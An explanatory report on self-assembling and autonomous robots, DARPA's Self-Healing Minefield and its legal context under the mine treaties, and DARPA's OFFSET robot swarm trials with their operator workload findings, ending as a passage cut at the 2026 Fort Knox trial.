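# Self-assembling autonomous machines and their security implications

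## What self-assembling and self-directed machines are

A self-assembling machine is a set of separate robotic units that move towards one another and fasten together into a single structure. A self-directed machine chooses its actions from its own sensing and computation, without a person commanding each step. *Decoding Modular Reconfigurable Robots* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) dates the field of self-assembling machines from CEBOT, a 1985 system whose units could approach, connect and separate independently. Self-assembly is attractive for defence and for protecting infrastructure because a barrier or bridge that puts itself together needs no crew at the site, and a machine built from interchangeable units might survive losing some of them. Self-assembly and self-direction are independent properties, and most machines built so far have much more of one than of the other.

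### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Self-assembly starts from scattered units. *SMORES-EP, a Modular Robot with Parallel Self-assembly* (2021) describes small wheeled robots that drive across a floor and dock with one another, carrying out several dockings at once.

Self-reconfiguration starts from a machine that is already connected. *Modular Self-Reconfigurable Robot Systems* (Yim, Shen and colleagues, 2007) defines such robots as machines that deliberately change shape by rearranging how their parts connect. *Evolutionary diversification via modular compliance for self-reconfigurable continuum robots* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-unit crawler that disconnects from itself at some points and connects at others to form a snake-like shape that fits into a narrow channel.

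Self-repair means restoring function after units break or disappear. The robots in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots* (Mathews, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) join into a larger body and can then remove or replace a faulty unit.

Self-replication means that a machine makes a working copy of itself. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a small modular robot that did this, though only while experimenters kept supplying it with modules, according to Cornell University's release *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005).

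A machine can have one of these abilities without having the others. The crawler that turns into a snake could not assemble itself from scattered parts, because a single unit can bend but cannot move itself to a chosen spot. Cai and colleagues therefore plan every change of shape so that the units stay connected throughout.

### Self-direction and the scale of human involvement

The clearest case of self-direction without any of the four abilities is a family of legged robots from Northwestern University. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots built from identical modules, each a pair of 24 cm rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a circuit board. A search algorithm tested body shapes in simulation, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) trained a controller for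 each. The team then built three of these designs and one of their own, and ran them outdoors over gravel, sand, mud and tree roots. The robots have no cameras and adjust their gait using only internal measurements of tilt, rotation and joint position. A four-legged version kept moving after the researchers removed several of its modules, using a controller trained for that purpose.

People assemble these robots with six sets of screws per joint. Yu and colleagues state that their machines cannot yet take in new modules, rearrange themselves to repair damage, or copy themselves. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the journal version, describes severed legs that roll home and "rejoin" the team. Being able to keep moving after damage is useful, but it is not self-repair. A severed leg can roll over concrete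 and uneven brick, though not over grass, and a person then has to bolt it back on.

How much people contribute is easiest to judge on a scale with four levels.

| Level | What people do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated | Command its movements from a distance | Carries out each command |
| Scripted | Prepare the whole sequence in advance, often with planning software, and start it | Runs the sequence without choosing a new one |
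| Supervised | Set the task, watch, and approve, correct or stop | Chooses its movements between interventions |
| Self-directed | Set the goal and start the machine | Chooses its movements from its own sensing and computation |

The crawler changed into a snake by following a sequence that a planner had worked out offline, although the change looks like a decision made on the spot. The Northwestern robots walk and right themselves at the self-directed level but wait for a command before they jump, so one machine can operate at different levels for different actions. Their controller ran on a remote computer that exchanged data with the robot over WiFi. Yu and colleagues say the programs for walking, jumping and righting are in principle small enough to run on board. Until the programs run there, the robots depend on a radio link that an opponent can jam or enter, even when no human is operating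 them.

A person normally sets the goal even for the most autonomous machines. Policy on autonomous weapons focuses on the narrower question of whether a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A machine could assemble itself with nobody involved while a person still made every decision to fire.

### Modules and docking

A module is a standard robotic unit that can join others to make a larger machine. Liang and colleagues point out that this ability to join physically separates these systems from an ordinary team of robots, which cooperate but stay apart. They also distinguish two kinds of module movement. Some modules can only bend or turn at a joint, which becomes useful once they are part of a chain. Others can travel by themselves on wheels, propellers or rotors, and these are the ones suited to self-assembly because they can reach each other.

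Most designs use identical modules so that any working unit can replace any failed one. Identical modules can also form many different bodies. Two of the Northwestern legs fit together in 435 distinct ways, and five in roughly 100 billion.

The drawback of self-assembly is that every unit must be a complete robot. Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Morphogenetic Assembly and Adaptive Control for Heterogeneous Modular Robots*, argue that this makes modules complex, heavy and expensive. They contrast it with external assembly, in which a builder robot carries simple blocks into place. Their own system, in which a builder assembles blocks, joints and wheels into working robots, has so far run in simulation. Externally assembled structures are less independent because they need a builder, but a buyer is much more likely to purchase enough cheap blocks for a wall than enough robots.

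Docking, the act of aligning two modules and fastening them together, is difficult in many designs. Michael Rubenstein, a roboticist who worked on the large swarm described below, told National Geographic for *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self organising robots* that "physical connection is always difficult", because everything around the dock tends to have to be designed to suit it. Designers also have to trade strength against convenience. The screwed joints on the Northwestern robots withstand 3.5 kilonewtons of tension, about the weight of 350 kg, but a person has to open them. The crawler's grippers open and close by themselves, but they hold on with rubber bands and Velcro, and Cai and colleagues say that field use will require docking that copes better with misalignment and dirt. Any machine meant to join up in surf, rubble or a minefield will need such docking first.

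### Centralised and distributed control

Control over which module goes where can be centralised or distributed. In centralised control, one computer plans for all the modules and sends them commands. In distributed control, each module computes its own next step from what it senses nearby and from its neighbours' messages.

*Self-Reconfiguring Robots*, an early overview in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, compares central and distributed planning. Engineers can analyse a central plan and guarantee how it will perform, but the central planners of the time moved one module at a time, which is impractical for a machine with thousands of modules. Distributed planning lets many modules move at once but is harder to analyse. In one distributed method the article describes, every module is given the desired final shape. Each module then uses local information to determine whether it needs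 to move, searches for a path through its neighbours, and leaves markers along that path. Several modules can do this at once without a common clock, and they reliably form the desired shape even though the order of events is unpredictable.

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (Zhu, Oguz and colleagues, 2024) notes that a central computer is a single point of failure, while purely distributed groups are difficult to design for a precise result, and proposes a hybrid. The merging robots of Mathews and colleagues are an earlier attempt at the same problem. Each robot runs its own controller when separate, but when robots join, a single controller takes over the whole body until they split again. An attacker who captures a central controller captures the machine, but would have to corrupt a distributed group through its members or the software they share.

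### A worked example: the Kilobots

The best-known demonstration of distributed control dates from 2014, when Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University had 1,024 small robots, called Kilobots, arrange themselves into shapes on a table. Few robot swarms had exceeded 100 members before then, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*.

A Kilobot is about 3 cm across and moves on two vibrating motors. It exchanges infrared messages with neighbours up to 10 cm away and can estimate the distance to each from the signal strength, but not the direction. It also cannot sense its own position on the table. The procedure works around these limits in five steps.

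1. A person places four seed robots beside the tightly packed crowd, to mark where the shape should begin and which way it should face. All the other robots carry the same program and a picture of the target shape.
2. *Gradient formation.* The seed sends out a number, which goes up by one each time a robot passes it on. Each robot thereby learns roughly how many steps it is from the seed. By comparing its number with those of its neighbours, it can tell whether it is on the outer edge of the crowd and free to move.
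3. *Edge-following.* Robots on the outer edge set off, a random few at a time to limit congestion. They keep to the rim of the crowd by measuring their distance from the robots there, and so work their way round to the seed.
4. *Localisation.* The seed robots define the origin of a coordinate system. If a stationary neighbour at (x₁, y₁) is at distance d₁, the newcomer must lie on the circle (x − x₁)² + (y − y₁)² = d₁². A second neighbour gives a second circle, and the two generally cross at two points. A third neighbour, not in line with the others, settles which point is right. Once the newcomer has stopped, later arrivals can use it as a reference.
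5. The robot checks its position against the picture. Once inside the shape it carries on along the edge until it is about to leave the shape again, or until it comes up beside a stationary robot with the same gradient number. There it stops for good, and the shape fills up in layers.

The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about 12 hours. The team ran 11 more trials with smaller groups, and every trial finished without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot.

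The researchers had a mathematical proof that the method works, but the proof assumes that every robot works properly. Among a thousand real robots, some motors fail and some robots get pushed out of place. A stalled robot blocks those behind it. A displaced robot keeps broadcasting its old coordinates, and the mistake can spread to every robot that relies on them. Neighbouring robots therefore check one another, and if the measured distance between two of them changes unexpectedly, the affected robot can restart its motors or recalculate its position. Smaller errors remained. Some finished shapes were warped or had gaps, traffic jams formed behind slow robots, and collisions created jagged patterns among the waiting robots that idealised models had not predicted.

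On the scale above, the Kilobots were self-directed once they had started, but they did not self-assemble in the strict sense because they stop next to one another without fastening together. They also did not choose what to build. Rubenstein told National Geographic that he would like robots to reach a body of water and form a bridge without being shown a picture of one. He called that "a whole other level of intelligence" that roboticists did not yet understand.

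### Where the field stands

Modules have since become more capable, and researchers have taken them onto water and into the air. The most recent broad assessment is *Modular reconfigurable robots* (Liang, Ijspeert and colleagues, 2026), a review published in *Science Robotics* in February. It finds that the field has made real progress from the laboratory towards practical use, but that a gap remains between what the technology offers and what particular users need. The review starts with three kinds of task (locomotion, manipulation and construction) and identifies the technology each would require. It sorts the obstacles into general hardware problems, general software problems and problems specific to one application.

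That complaint suggests the field has matured since 2019, when Knowable Magazine interviewed Mark Yim for *Robots designed to self-construct* and still described construction support, repair and the search for disaster survivors as hopes for the future. Yim also co-wrote the 2026 review. Yet new demonstrations of robots that physically attach to each other remain small. Electronics360's *Snail-like swarm bots work together to assemble structures as needed* (2026) describes five robots in Shenzhen, four of which stacked themselves into a leaning column so that the fifth could cross a gap between two tables. In August 2026, Cai and colleagues still listed module mobility, docking, scaling up and robustness as persistent problems. Anyone assessing a security proposal should ask which of these problems it has solved, and whether it has solved them outside a laboratory.

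### Claimed uses and the risks to test

The uses that researchers and trade writers propose have changed little in two decades. *Self-Reconfiguring Robots* already mentions building bridges and towers on the spot, repairing damaged structures, surveillance, replacing failed modules with spares, and a lamppost that turns itself into a barricade. Others have added boats that lock together into sea bases, robots that can cross minefields, and, in Robotics 24/7's *Robots Assemble*, a machine that builds walls, bridges and larger versions of itself. Most of these uses are logistics and engineering work that puts soldiers and repair crews in exposed places, and hardly any require the machine to be a weapon.

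One risk of these machines is loss of control, in which a machine keeps acting in ways its operators did not intend and cannot stop. The Kilobots gave a harmless example when their simple rules produced a jagged crowd that nobody had predicted. Loss of control would be more serious in machines that copy themselves, because their number could grow. The mathematician John von Neumann supplied the founding theory of such machines. The Cornell robots, however, stopped replicating whenever they ran out of modules.

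An attacker could also take over the machines. Units that run identical software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all. Robots that rely on their neighbours' messages are also exposed to a member that sends false information because of a fault or an attack, known as a Byzantine robot. The Kilobots' mutual checks were made to catch accidents, and a robot that consistently sent false information would be harder to catch.

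A machine's operators can deliberately misuse it without any malfunction or intrusion. A machine that can close a gap in a flood barrier can use the same hardware to block a road that people are trying to take out of a city.

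## Landmines that move to close gaps: DARPA's Self-Healing Minefield

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, developed the Self-Healing Minefield between June 2000 and April 2003. If an enemy cleared a lane through this anti-tank minefield, some of the remaining mines would jump into the lane on small rockets. The mines never fasten together, so this is self-repair by a group rather than self-assembly. DARPA demonstrated the system with 100 units, but the US Army never fielded it.

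The idea was about twenty years old by then. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2000) describes an American project from the early 1980s to develop a mine that would drag itself on crab-like claws. A small computer and a radio would have let a group of these mines rearrange themselves after losses. The project did not get far, because work on the weapon itself took priority.

### The case for mines that move

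The 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, prohibits its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. The United States did not sign it, but in 1998 the Clinton administration announced that it would sign by 2006 if it could field suitable alternatives to its anti-personnel mines and its "mixed" systems, according to the National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a study for the US government. A mixed system combines anti-tank mines with anti-personnel mines, which deter soldiers from walking in and removing the anti-tank mines.

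DARPA proposed to protect the anti-tank mines by having them move instead. An attacking force normally breaches a minefield by clearing one lane and sending its vehicles through. If mines keep moving into the lane, the attacker has to clear the whole area, which takes much longer. In The Register's *The self-healing, self-hopping landmine*, DARPA argues that "an open breach cannot be maintained" and that the enemy would have to use up the surrounding mines through repeated assaults or wide-area clearance.

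This argument is stronger for a column of vehicles that needs a lane to stay open than for soldiers on foot who have time to work. The National Research Council raised that problem for Raptor, another proposed network of anti-tank mines. It said that without anti-personnel mines or sensors that detect people, an enemy on foot might clear the mines, especially far from friendly forces. A hopping mine replaces one that a soldier has removed, but it doesn't stop the soldier from removing the next, and each hop takes a mine from somewhere else in the field. The design would therefore have given defenders more time to fire on the people clearing the mines, but an unwatched field would eventually have been depleted.

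### How the field worked

Aircraft or ground launchers would scatter the mines on the surface, as they already did with mines of similar size. Each mine carried a radio, sensors, a computer and a means of jumping. Once on the ground, the mines formed a radio network by themselves and could route messages around failed mines. They also synchronized their clocks and calculated their relative positions without GPS.

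Several teams worked on different designs. In some, according to The Register, algorithms used short-range radio networks to measure the distances between mines. As with the Kilobots, enough distances between neighbours determine the shape of the whole group. They don't determine the shape's location or orientation, or distinguish it from its mirror image. The mines can still find a gap, because a gap is part of the shape. Plotting the mines on an ordinary map also requires the surveyed positions of at least three mines that are not in a line.

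The mines stayed in constant contact, so when one exploded or was taken away, the others could detect that it had stopped responding. They then had to select which of them would fill the gap. *Self-healing minefield* (2004), the programme's own paper, describes how each mine calculates an appropriate response to the breach, and some then fire their rockets and hop into the path. In *MOBILE MINEFIELD*, a 2003 article on Military.com, Tom Altshuler, who had managed the programme at DARPA, said that the minefield "acts more like a fluid". Control is distributed among the mines, so there is no central computer for an enemy to destroy.

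### What DARPA demonstrated and what it only planned

The programme began with little evidence to support it. The National Research Council recorded that by August 2000 one institute had completed a preliminary modelling exercise and another had simulated a single battle with favourable results. Sandia National Laboratories had made a 2.27 kg device travel 6 to 7.5 metres through the air. DARPA had signed contracts of up to three years to prove the technology for a field of 50 mines.

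The programme exceeded that target. It had a working prototype after about 21 months, and after about 33 months it demonstrated 100 units, a large robot group for its time, at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. *Self-healing minefield* lists the main accomplishments as the radio network, the shared clock, the relative map, a new small rocket, and a system that could fire each of a mine's eight rockets independently. The clock and the map addressed one of the National Research Council's criticisms, that the early design used GPS, whose signal an enemy might block.

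Other goals remained plans. DARPA wanted fields of up to 1,000 mines, ten times the number at Fort Leonard Wood, with each mine able to jump repeatedly and cover hundreds of metres in total. A mine with eight rockets can make at most eight hops, while The Register describes a competing design that was to hold enough fuel for 100. The National Research Council had also asked for proof that the mines could jump in woods, shrubs and mud, and close a breach fast enough to matter in battle. The programme's list of accomplishments includes neither. Price was also an open question, because the Council expected a self-healing field to cost about twice as much to lay as one from Volcano, the Army's existing mine-scattering system.

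### Civilians, deminers and a network under attack

Campaigners against landmines objected less to this project than to anti-personnel mines. Marissa Vitagliano of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation told The Register that anti-tank mines were "less of a concern", and that her organisation favoured alternatives as long as a person controlled them. The hopping mines did not clearly meet that condition, because they were designed to respond without waiting for a person.

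Anti-tank mines can also kill civilians. In March 2026, images appeared to show American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines in a village near Shiraz, Iran, though CBS News could not independently verify them (*U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*). Iranian state television reported several deaths. One man reportedly died after picking up a mine that had landed near his car (Common Dreams, *'Heinous Weapons'*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found no sign of anti-personnel mines in the images. The BLU-91/B belongs to the air-dropped Gator system, which the National Research Council used as a model for the size and delivery of the self-healing mines. A self-healing minefield without anti-personnel mines would have been less dangerous to civilians, but still not safe.

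A deminer normally searches a strip of ground, marks it as safe and moves on, but the strip may not stay safe if nearby mines can still jump. The record of where mines were laid may also be wrong a week later. The planned mines would have limited this problem by destroying or deactivating themselves after a set time. Such features sometimes fail, however, as Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch pointed out in a 2004 Associated Press article that Defense Review's *Smart Mines* reproduces. A mine that failed to switch off might still be able to move.

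A network could make a minefield easier to clear, provided the radios still work after the fighting and the army that laid the mines is willing to share access to the network. The National Research Council expected future mines to report their exact locations and condition almost immediately, and this information could guide the people clearing them.

The network was also the easiest part to attack. The National Research Council listed jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) as unsolved problems. It warned that protecting the radio in every munition against jamming might cost too much, so armies should expect some loss of performance. If jamming stopped the mines from coordinating, they would presumably become an ordinary minefield that no longer closed its gaps. Deception could do more damage, because a captured mine that reported false losses would be a Byzantine robot and could draw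 its neighbours to one side of the field, leaving the other side thin. Frank Gaffney, founder of the Center for Security Policy, suspected in the same Associated Press article that an enemy would soon reverse-engineer radio-controlled mines and learn to manipulate them.

### How the law on mines applies

The Ottawa Convention classifies a mine by what sets it off, regardless of whether it can move. It bans members from having anti-personnel mines, which explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person, even if they later destroy themselves. A mine that only a vehicle can set off is outside the treaty. Germany applies this distinction to its new DM41 anti-tank mine, which only the pressure or impact of heavy vehicles can trigger, according to Defence24's *1.4 billion euros for new anti-tank mines*. The National Research Council judged that the Self-Healing Minefield complied with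 the convention for the same reason.

Whether a self-healing minefield complies with the Mine Ban Treaty could depend on its software. In 2005 the Army was planning a successor that would detect, classify and engage targets either under an operator's control or in an "autonomous mode". Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* argues that the autonomous mode appears to mean activation by the victim, which would make the system incompatible with the treaty. The objection carries weight because the system was to include anti-personnel as well as anti-vehicle effects. Congress had already directed the Army to ensure that its next intelligent minefield complied with the treaty, although the United States was not a member.

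The other relevant treaty is Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which binds the United States and also covers anti-tank mines. It requires whoever lays mines to record them, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and clear or safely maintain the minefield once active hostilities end. Anti-tank mines delivered by aircraft or artillery must, as far as feasible, have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise themselves and a back-up that deactivates them. The National Research Council expected DARPA to configure its mines to comply.

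The drafters wrote the protocol's recording rules for mines that stay where they land, so the rules fit moving mines badly. For mines delivered from a distance, the protocol accepts a record of the estimated area, fixed by reference points such as its corners, along with the number and type of mines and the time of laying. That record would remain formally correct if the mines moved only within the area, but would become false if any hopped across the boundary. An army could reduce this risk by programming a boundary into the mines, but mines that measure only their positions relative to one another would first need some fixed points on the ground. Whether the field also counts as an autonomous weapon system is a separate legal question.

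### Why the Army never fielded it

The Pentagon was still considering deployment in 2004, according to the Associated Press, although the policy behind the project had changed. In February of that year, the Bush administration rejected the Ottawa Convention and said it would keep developing both anti-personnel and anti-tank mines, provided that they did not remain active indefinitely. Mixed minefields could therefore stay in service, and the Army had less need for an expensive alternative.

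The Army then combined the Self-Healing Minefield with two other landmine-alternative projects to form the Intelligent Munitions System. Human Rights Watch calculated from budget documents that research and development for the three projects had cost $172 million between fiscal years 1999 and 2004. The Army requested a further $1.3 billion for the combined system up to 2011 and planned to produce the first units in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Landmine Warfare/Barrier* (2005) describes the system as a core part of Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a networked force.

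By 2011 the system was called Scorpion, and its munitions no longer hopped. Soldiers placed them on the ground and controlled them from a portable station up to 1.5 km away. The U.S. Army's *Landmine Warfare/Barrier* (2011), a budget document, records successful live-fire tests in fiscal 2010 and a decision to close the programme in fiscal 2011 "due to affordability". The Army transferred the anti-vehicle task to a cheaper extension of Spider, a networked system in which an operator decides whether to fire after an intruder touches a tripwire. The decision to give up mobility came before the closure, and the budget document does not explain it. The most likely reasons are the extra price of a hopping mine, its unproven performance on rough ground and the change of policy in 2004.

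### Networked mines and robot minelayers in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 the US Army asked for a system of anti-tank mines that are networked, like DARPA's, but do not move. The mines would report their condition to a soldier, who could switch off a whole field to let friendly troops or civilians through. The main requirements, according to The Drive's *The Army Wants Networked Mines That Leap Up To Attack*, are that one control station supervise up to 12 fields over radio links of about 5 km, and that its chance of wrongly showing a device as safe be one in a million. The "leap" in the title refers to the munition that a mine launches at a tank.

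An earlier top-attack design, the XM204, is part of the Army's plan to replace its ageing scatterable mines. Soldiers place each 36 kg unit by hand, and the Army ordered 117 of them for delivery in 2023, with full networking to follow, according to Janes. The Army requested $19.1 million for fiscal 2025 to develop networked munitions and mine-clearing equipment, according to HigherGov's *Landmine Warfare/Barrier*. Jamming remains the obvious weakness. Military Times' *Army researchers building ‘smart’ landmines for future combat* (2019) reported that an Army official expected an opponent of similar strength to jam the radio links that activate the mines then in use.

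Autonomous movement has shifted from the mine to the vehicle that lays it. On 19 May 2026, American soldiers remotely fired the Autonomous Volcano for the first time, at Camp Grayling in Michigan. Kowal (2026), in *Warfighter milestone*, describes it as the existing Volcano dispenser on a truck with an autonomous driving kit. It can lay up to 960 mines, which stay where they fall, in a barrier about 1,100 metres long and 120 metres wide.

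Robots already lay mines in combat in Ukraine. Russia has adapted its Shahed-type drones to drop anti-tank mines, and Ukraine says that mines laid by its drones and ground robots killed nearly 700 Russian troops in February 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Indian Army to get desi self-propelled mine buriers in Rs 767-cr deal*. A drone that drops a fresh mine into a cleared lane does the same job as a hopping mine, and the mine can be cheap and simple, but somebody has to notice the gap and send the drone. India's defence research agency still lists smart minefields and autonomous mines among its development goals, so DARPA's older approach may return.

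Automation also helps the side that clears mines. *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes an October 2025 demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in which an uncrewed vehicle from RACER, a DARPA programme for off-road driving, autonomously cleared a lane through a minefield. DARPA justified the Self-Healing Minefield by the losses an enemy would suffer if forced to attack the same ground repeatedly. Those attacks put fewer soldiers at risk when the lead vehicle has no crew.

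### The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention

The treaty that prompted the project has lost members on Russia's border. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Three other states joined, and the treaty now has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

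The five governments had a legal reason to leave the treaty while at peace. A member can leave six months after giving notice, but a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. Human Rights Watch calls the suspension unlawful. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) is sympathetic to the military case for mines but finds Ukraine's legal argument hard to sustain, because the convention exists to restrain the use of anti-personnel mines in war. Ukraine has since used drone-delivered anti-personnel mines.

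Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). In December 2025 the US Department of War rescinded the 2023 instructions that implemented limits on anti-personnel mines, and ordered officials to recommend a new policy within 90 days. States that allow themselves anti-personnel mines can use them to protect their anti-tank mines, so they have little reason to pay for anti-tank mines that hop. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, including at least 5,078 civilians.

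## Robot groups in combat trials: from DARPA's OFFSET to the tests of 2026

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to let a small infantry unit direct up to 250 flying and driving robots in a city. The robots could cover for one another, like the hopping mines of the Self-Healing Minefield, though they never fastened together. When a drone's battery ran low, for example, another could take over its task. By the last experiment, one operator could direct a group of 100 or more robots, at least while the radio network was working.

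### The six field experiments

DARPA paid two companies, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, to build complete systems, each with its own robots, network and command software. Smaller teams contributed individual technologies. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman system and lists what the company tested in each field experiment. There were six experiments, numbered FX-0 to FX-6, because FX-5 was cancelled due to COVID-19.

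| Experiment | Date | Site | What Northrop Grumman tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | New York Fire Department training site | Basic robot software, indoors |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Software for several robots and a first command interface |
| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Surveillance, with control by tablet and virtual reality |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Networking for a large group |
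| FX-4 | June 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Improved tactics and an augmented-reality display |
| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | The full-size group, mixing real and simulated robots |

The tasks became harder over time. At Fort Benning the robots had to find a mock city hall, form a perimeter around it and secure an objective inside, in runs of up to 30 minutes, according to DARPA's *Teams Test Swarm Autonomy in Second Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2019). At Fort Campbell the runs lasted up to 3.5 hours, and the robots searched for a fictional biological weapon in a training town of about 45 buildings. The organisers put up 1,901 printed tags to represent enemy fighters, bombs, medics and intelligence. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close. A neutralised robot had to abandon its task until a simulated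 medic revived it.

Northrop Grumman brought 274 robots to Fort Campbell: 158 quadcopters, 97 wheeled rovers and 19 fixed-wing aircraft that take off vertically. Raytheon had planned to bring 250 but brought 139 drones and 44 rovers, as Brown and Adams (2023) report in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) puts the combined operation at more than 300 robots. Many of these did not move. In the largest joint run, Northrop Grumman had 181 vehicles in place and Raytheon 140. Raytheon later added 50 simulated vehicles and sent out 110 of the resulting 190.

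### How one person gave the orders

Raytheon's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. To have a building searched, the commander selected it and asked for surveillance. A central program called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free drones with suitable equipment, four with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each drone climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, planned its own route, descended to read any tags and returned to its starting point. The commander could also name particular vehicles, but that took longer. The team planned the opening moves in advance, and the commander started each phase with a single command. In an account from Oregon State University, Julie Adams, a roboticist on the team, compared the commander to an American football quarterback who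 picks a play and makes small adjustments.

Task allocation was therefore centralised and route planning was distributed. Northrop Grumman's operator sketched areas and routes on a map with a mouse. One opening plan sent three fixed-wing aircraft to scan the town, quadcopters to survey three zones a minute later, and rovers along a marked road a minute after that. The operator needed 14 sketches and nine tactics to use all the available robots.

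Taranta and colleagues explain the arithmetic behind such numbers with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003. It estimates how many similar robots one person can operate:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and IT, the interaction time, is how long it takes to give it new instructions. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and needs ten seconds of instruction, one person can handle 61 robots. If something goes wrong and each robot needs attention every minute, the limit falls to seven. Instructing five robots with one command raises the limit, because the operator spends less time on each. Jobs that need close coordination lower it. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey of earlier research, likewise found that workload can stay constant as a group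 grows, provided that people command the group rather than individual robots.

### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They measured the workload of Raytheon's two commanders during 12 runs in November 2021. Four runs took place in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles only, and eight in the training town. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

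Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%, although the paper gives 3.2%) were in the overload range. The average score was about 47, well inside the normal range. The study later appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*, according to IEEE Spectrum.

The overload came in bursts. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the commander had orders to launch as many of 91 real vehicles as possible and keep them busy. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores showed overload, and the share fell below 5% after the visitors left. The longest continuous overload of the experiment lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, before the main group had taken off, while the team was struggling with a failing network. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the automatic allocation and had to choose every vehicle by hand. The fan-out formula predicts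 this pattern, because a fault that shortens the neglect time can overload an operator with only a few robots.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the headline answer. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so a soldier with a few weeks of training, in real danger, might do considerably worse. The figure of 100 also includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November the commander sent out 103 vehicles, but only 74 were real. When Raytheon placed 140 real vehicles at the start two days later, two commanders shared the work. Vision probably accounted for a large part of the effort, but the team could not measure it because the headset had no eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft.

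"One operator" also leaves out most of the people involved. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 Northrop Grumman robots. The team also included a commander who made the decisions, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer. Roughly 13 robots per person is still a large number, but an army would have to train, feed and protect the whole team.

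### What went wrong at Fort Campbell

Raytheon's robots communicated over LTE, a mobile-phone technology, and each needed a clear line of sight to the base station. Buildings and trees regularly cut them off. On 17 and 18 November the network itself failed several times, and restarting it meant restarting all the vehicles. The commander said afterwards that "we were flying blind" during one period of delay, when the positions on the commander's display were at least half a minute old.

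The robots' GPS positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team kept them 5 metres apart, and at that spacing 240 vehicles would not fit in the launch area. Drones taking off also got in each other's way and had to hover while they looked for another route, which drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. Most blockages on 16 November cleared within 30 seconds. In simulations by Brown and Adams, launching in two waves reduced the congestion, but too many waves made it worse again.

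Raytheon's cheapest drones began to fall from the air on 17 November in gusts of 28 miles per hour. Errors in their sensors and position estimates kept Northrop Grumman's rovers from steering precisely enough to enter buildings, so the company took part mainly in the opening surveillance phase and hardly at all in the later raid.

The simulated defences neutralised so many of Raytheon's robots near the start that the organisers allowed a "mobile medic", a person who walked through the launch area reviving drones with a Bluetooth device. Other people changed the batteries by hand. Without this help the group could not have kept going for hours, and a real army cannot revive a drone that has been shot down.

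### The Fort Knox trial of October 2026

DARPA's trial at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026 used only four vehicles, but they were built for open country and rough ground. They came from RACER, the off-road driving programme whose vehicle had cleared a minefield lane a year earlier. According to a DARPA blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the four "worked as a team" to survey the terrain and search for enemy forces. *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, describes the sequence of events in more detail, based on a US Army article.

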